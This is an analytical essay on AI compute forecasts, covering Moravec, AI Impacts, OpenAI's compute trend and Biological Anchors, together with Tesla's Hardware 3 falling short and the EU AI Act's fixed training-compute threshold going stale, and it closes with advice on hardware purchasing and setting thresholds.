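Between the last two forecasts, Moravec made the target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than he had thought. Someone who compared only the dates would think the forecast had been stable.

Grace (2015), at AI Impacts, did a similar calculation with five estimates of the brain's speed. She put the price of one FLOP/s at 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour and assumed that it fell tenfold every four years. Hardware would become competitive when it cost $100 an hour, roughly what a skilled person earns.

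| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

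Grace also disagreed with Moravec's price limit. A $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. She thought someone would build an AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

Her case for watching hardware was more cautious than Moravec's. She thought human-level AI might follow soon after brain-equivalent hardware if the brain uses simple methods, but that cheap hardware would hardly help if the brain uses methods nobody understands. Since she couldn't rule out either, she thought human-level AI was unusually likely to arrive around when brain-equivalent hardware did.

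AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turned the calculation into a formula:

**T = ln(H ÷ C) ÷ ln R**

*T* is the number of years until hardware does as much computation per dollar as a brain. *H* is the brain's performance per dollar (4 to 130 billion FLOP/s), *C* is that of cheap hardware in 2017 (0.3 to 30 billion), and *R* is the yearly factor by which hardware improves (1.16 to 1.78). The extremes give −14 and 41 years, where a negative number means the date has already passed. AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that the date had passed, 45% that it would come by 2040 and 25% that it would come later.

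One input to these forecasts, the hardware trend, can now be measured. At an H100's 2024 rental price and peak 16-bit speed, one FLOP/s for an hour cost 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ dollars. That is 1/29 of Grace's 2015 price, whereas her trend implied about 1/180. The comparison is rough, because the H100 figure is a rental price and 16-bit numbers make newer chips look better. Taken at face value, it means the price fell tenfold every 6.2 years instead of every four.

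Replacing only that input moves Grace's third date from 2027 to about 2033 and her last from 2055 to about 2077. Changing the brain estimate instead moves the date by 46 years, from 2009 to 2055. Her range would therefore have been very wide even if she had known chip prices exactly. In the 2017 formula, where the highest brain estimate is only 34 times the lowest, fixing *R* at the measured 1.45 narrows the range from 55 years to about 22.

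Moravec's hardware forecast did well. Grace converts his estimate to 30 trillion FLOP/s, and in 2017 $1,000 bought between 0.3 and 30 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the price used. At the best 2017 price, $1,000 was therefore already enough to buy the computing power he estimated. Starting from the worst price, it would be enough by about 2029 if the measured trend continued.

By Moravec's estimate, a brain's worth of computing became cheaper than a well-paid person in about 2009, but AI did not replace people then. AI Impacts noted that if the likely period for brain-equivalent hardware had already begun, the absence of human-level AI was some evidence against hardware mattering far more than software.

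The cheap hardware did make large training runs affordable. GPT-3, which used the most training compute of any language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would have needed about a century to train it, so developers bought thousands of faster chips and ran them together. Moravec had expected nobody to use such an expensive machine for AI. The expense made sense because a developer can serve millions of users with copies of one trained model.

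In a comment on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says Moravec erred by failing to distinguish running a model from training one. Alexander gives the predicted date as 2010, which is earlier than the dates for cheap machines in Moravec's own account. But Moravec had made that distinction in 1998. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would train programs for manufacturers to copy into every robot. Such a machine would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year, roughly 30 times as many operations as GPT-3's training took. Moravec had a reasonable idea of the scale of training, but he based his date on a price that left training out.

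Moravec also didn't expect intelligence to arrive at the same time as the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that computers running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, a date that can't be scored yet. His forecast for the 2020s was about the price of machines, so it shouldn't be cited as a failed prediction of human-level AI.

### A trend that doubled every 3.4 months

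OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the training compute of the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown about 11.5 times a year, and more than 300,000 times in total. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI advised people to prepare for far more capable systems as long as the trend lasted, but did not predict that it would.

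Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how long such growth in compute use could last. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, reports that he found the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute developers used. Spending had to rise to cover the difference, and the post concluded that even Google and Amazon could sustain this for only about two and a half more years.

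The post also compared the trend with the brain's computation. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, a brain does roughly 10²⁵ operations in its first 18 years. The post predicted a training run of that size within a year if the trend held and within five years if it slowed. GPT-4 reached about that level in 2023, four years after the post. The next milestone was 300 years of brain activity, or about 10²⁶ operations. The post chose 300 years because AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, had played about as many games as a person could in that time. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Neither model could do everything an adult can, so this way of counting the brain's computation didn't give a reliable date for human-level AI either.

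The fullest reply was a 2022 CSET report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, also titled *AI and Compute*. The report extended the trend and compared the cost of a single leading model with US GDP. If the price of computation stayed the same, the model would cost more than GDP in June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, this would happen in November 2026.

The hardware price therefore changes the date when the cost reaches GDP by only five months. Dividing the starting cost by ten would change it by about eleven months, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The growth rate matters much more. When the report appeared in January 2022, the extrapolated cost was 15.6 doublings below GDP. With growth of 4 times a year, about the rate that Epoch AI has measured for notable models, those doublings would take nearly eight years instead of four and a half, and the cost would reach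 GDP in late 2029.

No model costs anything close to that. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) put the year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of GDP. That is about a fiftieth of the extrapolated cost of a single model.

The trend had broken before CSET published. AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, was the most demanding system in OpenAI's analysis and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. CSET reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, or twice AlphaGo Zero's total. The 3.4-month trend implied a rise of several hundred times over the same period. On that trend, training runs would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2020, four and a half years before Grok-3. By Grok-3's release, the extrapolation was about 60,000 times too high.

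Part of the error arose because the data ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Fitting a line through it made the forecast start too high and rise too steeply. The growth rate measured since then also depends on the starting point. Compute grew about 2.6 times a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok-3, but roughly 4 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok-3. A forecaster can detect this problem in advance by refitting the line without the last point.

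CSET was right that the growth could not last. It cited the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of managing traffic between the many processors that train a large model. But it also predicted a partial turn away from using more compute, towards better algorithms and systems built for particular applications. Its example was AlphaFold, a program that made great progress on an old problem in biology without record amounts of computing. It recommended that governments attract and train talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute.

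Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept buying enormous numbers of chips. OpenAI alone planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. The extrapolation could not have ruled this out, because it showed only that growth of 11.5 times a year must end, not what rate would follow. Even if growth slows to 4 times a year, compute still rises about a thousandfold in five years.

### Biological Anchors

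Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, accounted for improvements in software. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation the brain does, then used that to estimate the computation needed to train a similarly capable neural network with 2020 software. She assumed that this amount would fall over time as algorithms improved. Finally, she compared the cost of the computation with what a rich company or government might spend.

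The training requirement was the hardest part to estimate, so Cotra took a weighted average of several "anchors". One was based on the computation in a human brain, and another counted the computation in all animals' brains over the course of evolution. The median date was in the early 2050s.

For software, Cotra relied mainly on the AlexNet study, in which the required compute halved every 16 months. She also cited commercial programs for solving optimisation problems, whose running time had halved about every 13 months, and a summary of six older fields with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a longer halving time for a transformative model, because researchers could tune their methods directly for a narrow test such as ImageNet but not for a model that didn't exist yet. She added that such a model might require progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language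 and motor control. Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

In 2023, Tom Davidson revised the model for Open Philanthropy. He let AI speed up research into better AI, which brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares the two forecasts with measurements from Epoch AI. The figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model.

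| | Assumed yearly factor | Measured yearly factor | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 65-fold |
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 230-fold |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed software factor. Cotra and Davidson expected software efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured 200%. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, which make up most of the second row. Alexander adds in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra almost exactly predicted the compute of the largest model of 2025.

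A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs about 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. Dividing 12 by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the number of years from 2020 to human-level AI.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 times a year | 2042 |
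| AlexNet rate without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Measured physical compute only | 4.6 | 2038 |
| Measured software rate only | 8.3 | 2033 |
| Both measured rates | 10.7 | 2032 |

The first row gives 2042 instead of Cotra's 2050s, mostly because she assumed that spending and software progress would eventually level off. The dates are therefore useful only for comparison with each other. Correcting the software rate alone moves the date by nine years, and correcting physical compute alone moves it by four. Cotra's downward adjustment also made the date about four years later, but even the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have been much too slow.

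The "measured" software rate is Epoch AI's central estimate, but published estimates range from 1.6 times a year to 20 or more, depending on which gains they include. Cotra's error after five years is threefold if software efficiency grew 1.6 times a year, and about 27,000-fold if it grew 10 times a year. Part of the measured gain may also depend on scale. If so, faster growth in physical compute helped to cause the faster software progress, and replacing one input at a time attributes to software some of the effect of compute.

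### Competing explanations for the late date

Most of the critics agree that Bio Anchors gave a date that was too late, although nobody can check the date until transformative AI arrives or the 2050s pass without it. The evidence so far is that one of the model's main inputs has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

Alexander thinks the method was sound but failed because one parameter, software progress, was badly underestimated. He thinks the estimate was low because AlexNet's result was an easy target, where researchers had already found most of the savings, and progress is faster at the frontier. That can't be the whole reason, because Erdil and Besiroglu later found a wide interval for the rate, which shows it was uncertain even for image recognition.

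Crox's recalculation also suggests that the software rate accounts for less of the error. According to Alexander, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed two inputs. Updating only the growth rates, for both physical compute and software, moved the date of full economic automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the training requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and his final estimate of about 2030 allows for slower growth in the future.

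Crox's requirement was lower because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he had only suggestive evidence for this. Alexander considers the anchors unimportant, because dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes Cotra's result. But Crox changed the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, which mattered more than the growth rates did, and no observation has yet confirmed either his requirement or Cotra's. The software rate was clearly too low, but correcting it alone would not have produced a trustworthy date.

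Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to the whole method when the draft came out. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm that no estimate of algorithmic progress could capture. Alexander replies that no such shift had occurred by early 2026. He considers the move to reasoning models around 2024 interesting but too small to qualify. Some critics of his review answer that this move was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

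Epoch AI valued reasoning techniques at about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve. At Cotra's growth rate, that increase would take a little under two years, so reasoning techniques explain only a small part of the error. They did weaken the link between the largest training run and the best system, as GPT-5 showed, and a model that forecasts only training compute can't capture that. Reasoning models therefore support a limited version of Yudkowsky's objection. Their effect on capability can still be converted roughly into effective compute, but that might not be true of a more radical replacement.

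Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. This is a good reason to allow for earlier dates, but it doesn't provide a rate at which better methods will arrive. In the 1970s, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. An early forecast based on that belief would have been wrong by decades.

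Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised how the model handled uncertainty. Cotra had entered values such as the software rate as single numbers, but Hobbhahn wanted distributions that change over time. He thought the single numbers made the model overconfident, and the review supports him, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Hobbhahn also guessed that software would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data.

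Distributions would have helped only if they were much wider than the range in the published evidence. Cotra cited halving times of 13 to 36 months, which correspond to gains of 1.9 to 1.3 times a year. In the simplified model, those rates give arrival dates from 2037 to 2042, while the measured software rate gives 2033.

Other forecasters gave ranges and still missed. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Epoch AI's estimates with those from a forecasting tournament. The tournament's "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave a 90% interval for software progress that converts to a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year. The experts gave 1.4 to 1.7, and Epoch AI 1.6 to 4.5. The superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year, against Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. Cotra's single number for spending was closer to what happened than their range. When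 an input has one good study behind it, its interval should allow for the possibility that the study measured the wrong thing.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have determined Cotra's date in advance. If she had chosen a faster software rate, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable again. The commenter notes that her 2022 revision contained about five changes, all of which shortened the timeline, and none was a simple increase in the software rate. Alexander doubts this explanation, because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from and little freedom to choose another rate. Her bold and accurate forecast of spending also counts against it. Nobody can rule out this kind of bias, but forecasters can guard against it in new work by writing down the inputs and their ranges before calculating a date.

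David Schneider-Joseph found a different weakness, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra needed a starting point for software as well as a rate of improvement, and she guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on how other human inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

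That contradicts the rest of her model. Even at 30% a year, software improves about 190-fold in 20 years, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is almost the whole gap she was estimating. A starting point that stays the same for 20 years can't be a measurement of 2020 software. Forecasters can check their own work for this problem without waiting for the outcome, by repeating the estimate as if the year were 2000. If the answer doesn't change even though the model assumes software has improved since then, the estimate contains no information about current software.

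## Setting hardware purchases and legal compute thresholds years ahead

A forecaster can quickly replace an expired forecast, but some decisions fix an amount of hardware or compute for years while developers keep changing the software. A carmaker can't quickly replace a computer it has already built into millions of cars, and a compute limit in a law stays the same until somebody amends it.

Tesla built a car computer that was not powerful enough for later software. The European Union made the opposite error when it tied its strictest AI rules to an amount of training compute, because developers now need much less compute to reach the capabilities that threshold was meant to indicate.

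### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla announced in October 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. It sold a software package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla later gave FSD buyers a newer computer, Hardware 3, and maintained that this one was enough for full self-driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉为 HW3 车主开放 FSD 转移方案，购新车同步可享折扣* (2026).

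Tesla's Hardware 3 appeared in April 2019. It had two chips, each with a peak speed of 72 trillion operations a second and a peak memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second. Tesla advertised their combined speed of 144 trillion operations a second.

Tesla's driving networks then outgrew Hardware 3. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* (2026) describes how Hardware 3 cars stayed on version 12.6 of FSD while cars with the next computer, Hardware 4, moved to version 14. On 22 April 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning driving with nobody watching. He added that Tesla had once thought it would, according to Stumpf, in *Tesla Says It Will Need To Build Micro Factories*. Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026) reports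 that Musk blamed Hardware 3's memory bandwidth, which he said was one-eighth of Hardware 4's.

新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026) gives the memory bandwidth of Tesla's Hardware 3 as 48 gigabytes a second and that of Hardware 4 as 384. If a car has to read its whole network from memory 20 times a second, Hardware 3 can use a network of at most 2.4 gigabytes and Hardware 4 one of at most 19.2. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit, so a buyer who compared only the advertised trillions of operations per second would have missed the memory constraint.

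A hardware fault caused part of the gap. In December 2026 Musk said the difference should have been only threefold and blamed a bug in a component that another company had designed, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). The 2019 specification is consistent with his threefold figure, because two chips at 68 gigabytes a second make 136, a little over a third of Hardware 4's 384. Tesla's case is therefore only partly about software. Without the bug, Hardware 3 could have held a network nearly three times as large, but still far smaller than Hardware 4's.

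### Whether a smaller network could have worked

Hardware 3's defenders can reply that developers keep finding ways to do the same job with smaller models. Tesla itself began releasing such a model in June 2026, a distilled version of the Hardware 4 network called "v14 Lite". Early descriptions put it at roughly 15% of the original size, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026). Hardware 3 has one-eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth, so it would need about 1.2 times as long to read this network as Hardware 4 needs to read the full one. The small version can park, reverse and start a trip from a parking space, but still needs a supervising driver. Some owners report large improvements, and others describe indecision and braking for no reason.

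An eightfold gap would close in 1.9 years if the network needed for a given standard of driving shrank by a factor of 3 each year, and in 4.4 years if it shrank by a factor of 1.6. But those rates come from the training compute of language models, and driving networks may shrink much more slowly. Compression also can't recover detail that the cameras never recorded. Hardware 3 cameras have 1.2 megapixels and Hardware 4 cameras have 5, which is why Tesla's retrofit would replace the older cameras too.

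Nobody knows how small a network could be and still drive safely without supervision. Even on Hardware 4, customers must still watch the road. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, expects that to change around the second quarter of 2027. Musk's admission is good evidence that Tesla has stopped trying to reach unsupervised driving on Hardware 3, and weaker evidence that nobody could. The difference matters little to owners, because the first Hardware 3 cars turned seven in April 2026 and would be eleven if a small enough network arrived in 2030.

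Tesla could measure how much computation its 2019 software used, but not how much unsupervised driving would need, because no system of any size had achieved it in an ordinary car. Anyone who promises that hardware will be sufficient for a capability nobody has achieved has to forecast both how much computation it will need at first and how that amount will change.

Musk now makes a similar claim for Hardware 4. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was enough for "superhuman driving" and that the next chip, AI5, would go into Tesla's humanoid robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). He has better evidence this time, since Tesla already operates robotaxis based on its Model Y. But Tesla plans a revised Hardware 4 with twice the memory and only about 10% more computing speed, so its engineers evidently want more memory,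 which is what Hardware 3 ran out of.

### What owners have been offered

In April 2026 Musk said that people who had bought FSD outright could either trade in their car at a discount for one with Hardware 4 or have Tesla replace the computer and cameras. Service centres would be too slow at replacing them, so he proposed "micro-factories" in large cities. Stumpf points out that the offer left out owners who subscribed to FSD by the month, and those who had bought the car planning to subscribe once it could drive itself.

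The retrofit has since come to look less likely. In July Musk suggested that it might make more sense to wait for a later computer, according to UA.News' *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade* (2026). Shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place before Tesla's October earnings call, but Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones. On 3 December Musk agreed that FSD buyers could transfer the package to a new Hardware 4 car at a discount. He gave no amount, start date or conditions, and owners would have to buy another Tesla to benefit. *Tesla отказывается от апгрейда HW3 ради перехода на AI4* (2026) adds that Tesla had still not announced a retrofit programme.

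Retrofitting the cars appears possible. In August an outside team announced that it had installed Hardware 4 in a 2022 Model 3, using adapters to keep the camera cables, although only the first camera was working at that point. Analysts guessed that Tesla might charge $3,000 to $5,000 for an official retrofit. The news site Electrek estimates that there are about 4 million Hardware 3 owners, according to UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package*. At those prices, converting every car would cost roughly $12 billion to $20 billion, though Tesla's April offer covered only the minority of owners who had bought FSD. Tesla also faces class actions in the United States, China and Australia, and nearly 7,000 owners have joined a claim in the Netherlands.

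Delay can make such a promise more expensive to keep. Musk has said that higher component prices roughly doubled the cost of the Hardware 4 computer, so a company that had planned to keep its promise with ever cheaper chips would have had to pay more during the 2026 shortage.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

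Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, ten times the threshold. If software cuts the requirement by a factor *r* each year, the capability reaches the threshold after

**t = log 10 ÷ log r**

If software efficiency improves 3-fold each year, *t* is 2.1 years. If it improves 10-fold, the central estimate for developers catching up with an existing capability, *t* is one year. After *t* years, a developer can train a model with the same capability and stay below the compute threshold.

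Meanwhile, ordinary models are reaching the threshold because training compute for notable models has grown about 4 times a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold passes it after 1.7 years, and one at a hundredth after 3.3. A developer with a fixed budget also passes it eventually, as chips improve. At the 2024 rental price and one-third utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $14 million, a large sum for a university but a small one for a technology company. As of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

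The threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a fixed capability and too low to identify the frontier. The table shows what the threshold would have needed to be when enforcement began, about 2.65 years after the political agreement.

| Purpose of the threshold | Yearly change | Level needed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch what took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 | ÷ 3 | 5 × 10²³ |
| The same, with faster software progress | ÷ 10 | 2 × 10²² |
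| Keep pace with the best-performing models | × 1.55 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Keep pace with notable models in general | × 4 | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The proposed revisions would mostly keep the threshold aimed at the most advanced models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think a particular capability gets harder to track with a compute threshold as software improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

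If training compute grew fourfold each year, as many developers would be over the line again 1.7 years after that tenfold increase in the threshold. The increase would also exempt some powerful systems. If software had become 3 times as efficient each year since December 2023, a run of just under 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2026 would match one of about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with December 2023 software. Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator who wants to concentrate on the leading developers, but it is a poor choice for one worried about what any model above a certain level of capability can do.

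### Why inference compute escapes

The AI Act counts the computation "used for training", and Erben and colleagues propose that this include all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's weights. Their definition includes reinforcement learning but excludes letting the finished model reason for longer, because that leaves its weights unchanged. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on inference.

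Developers can shift compute from training to inference, which training-compute thresholds don't count. *Beyond Training* gives an illustrative example in which a capability that needs 10²⁶ training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts. That reduction would take a model from ten times the EU threshold to a tenth of it. Each answer would take more compute, but a criminal or a foreign agency may need only a few answers.

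A company could also greatly improve someone else's model without triggering the rules for modified models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company becomes responsible for the result as a systemic-risk model only if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first reasoning models got large gains from post-training that used about a hundredth of their pre-training compute. Adding such training to a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the amount that triggers the rule.

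An international limit on training could have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can't efficiently join a large training run. This would help inspectors rule out secret training while leaving plenty of compute for inference (answering users' requests). They accept that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training as well.

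### What the EU has done about the number

Article 51 of the Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a faster procedure that, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), does not need Parliament's full approval. The Act contains no formula or timetable for the change.

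According to the text published by Prighter, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. If someone notices a small model that relies on heavy compute use at inference, this power could cover it.

In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*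 (2026). In April 2026 it had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. *Beyond Training* still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the rule in force in September 2026.

Enforcement has moved faster. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some to developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

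An outdated threshold also leaves fewer inspectors for each model. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about two to four people per model if the threshold covers the top 10 to 20 models, but less than one if it covers 50.

### Buying hardware for software that will change

Hardware buyers should leave spare capacity where the software is likely to need it. Tesla's Hardware 3 had high arithmetic speed but too little usable bandwidth. Buyers should run a larger model than today's on a sample of the hardware to see which resource runs out first. This test might also have exposed the bandwidth bug before Tesla had sold millions of cars.

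Spare hardware capacity lasts only a limited time. If the software's needs grow 1.5 times a year, hardware with three times the capacity needed today lasts 2.7 years. If they double every year, it lasts 1.6 years. A car that must keep up with the software for ten years would need 58 times today's capacity in the first case and about 1,000 times in the second. For equipment used that long, it is cheaper to put the computer in a module that a technician can swap, and to install good sensors at the start if replacing them later would mean taking the product apart.

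Buying hardware in stages is better than buying it all at once. Suppose a company needs $1 million of hardware today and expects its needs to double every year for three years. It can buy eight times today's capacity now, or add capacity each year as price-performance improves by a factor of 1.5 annually.

| What happens | Buy everything now | Buy each year |
|---|---|---|
| Needs double yearly and chips improve as expected | $8 million | $3.7 million |
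| The same, but prices are 87% higher after one year, then improve as expected | $8 million | $8.7 million |
| New software keeps needs at today's level | $8 million | $1 million |

The 87% is how much the price of one Nvidia workstation chip rose in the recent shortage. Even with that increase, the company that waits pays only about 9% more, and in the ordinary case it saves more than half. Its bigger risk is being unable to get the chips. A company that can't take that risk might buy the first two years' capacity now and pay a supplier for the option to buy the rest later. It may also have to reserve power and building space early, since those can take years to arrange.

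Contracts should cover hardware upgrades that new software may require. Tesla's customers had a broad promise about what their cars would eventually do, with no date or remedy. A useful contract specifies the result the system must achieve, the deadline, and who pays for replacement parts, including sensors. It should also cover buyers who subscribe to the software, and provide a refund if no upgrade arrives. Sellers should include the expected cost of upgrades in their accounts. If a company sells an $8,000 software package and thinks there is a 50% chance that each car will need a $4,000 retrofit, it should set aside $2,000 per sale.

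### Writing a threshold that can move

**Compute thresholds work better when paired with a capability test.** A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, so a compute threshold gives regulators early warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the study by Erben and colleagues, recommends using compute as a first filter that leads to notification and closer examination, and using evaluations to help choose appropriate safeguards. Regulators can then exempt models that exceed the threshold but prove weak when tested. To find strong models below the threshold, they also need to test some of the models there.

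One proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores on several benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics and programming, into a single measure. A regulator would compare each model's score with a reference model's. The regulator would not have to guess how efficient software will become, but benchmarks also become outdated. The score also depends on how much inference the examiner allows. A test that allows only short answers would miss the same models that the training threshold misses, so examiners should repeat it with the largest inference budget that a determined user could afford.

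**Set the review date from the fastest-moving term.** A regulator can decide how large an error it will accept and calculate how soon each trend produces it. For a threefold error, the intervals are:

| Trend | Yearly factor | Time to a threefold error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.5 | 2.7 years |
| Software, when training from scratch | 3 | 1 year |
| Training compute of notable models | 4 | 10 months |
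| Software, when catching up with others | 10 | 6 months |

A legal compute threshold aimed at the frontier needs review at least every ten months, and one aimed at a fixed capability at least every six. A review schedule based on Moore's law would be far too slow for either. A hardware buyer can do the same calculation with the growth in compute per job from the company's own records.

A review helps only if the regulator can act on it in time. If changing the threshold takes a year, the error can grow three- to tenfold in the meantime. A law could instead change the threshold every year by default, unless the regulator decides otherwise. Developers would still need to know which threshold applies before they commit chips to a run, which is the point at which Erben and colleagues suggest they should notify the authorities. The regulator could therefore publish each year's threshold in advance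 and apply it only to runs that start afterward.
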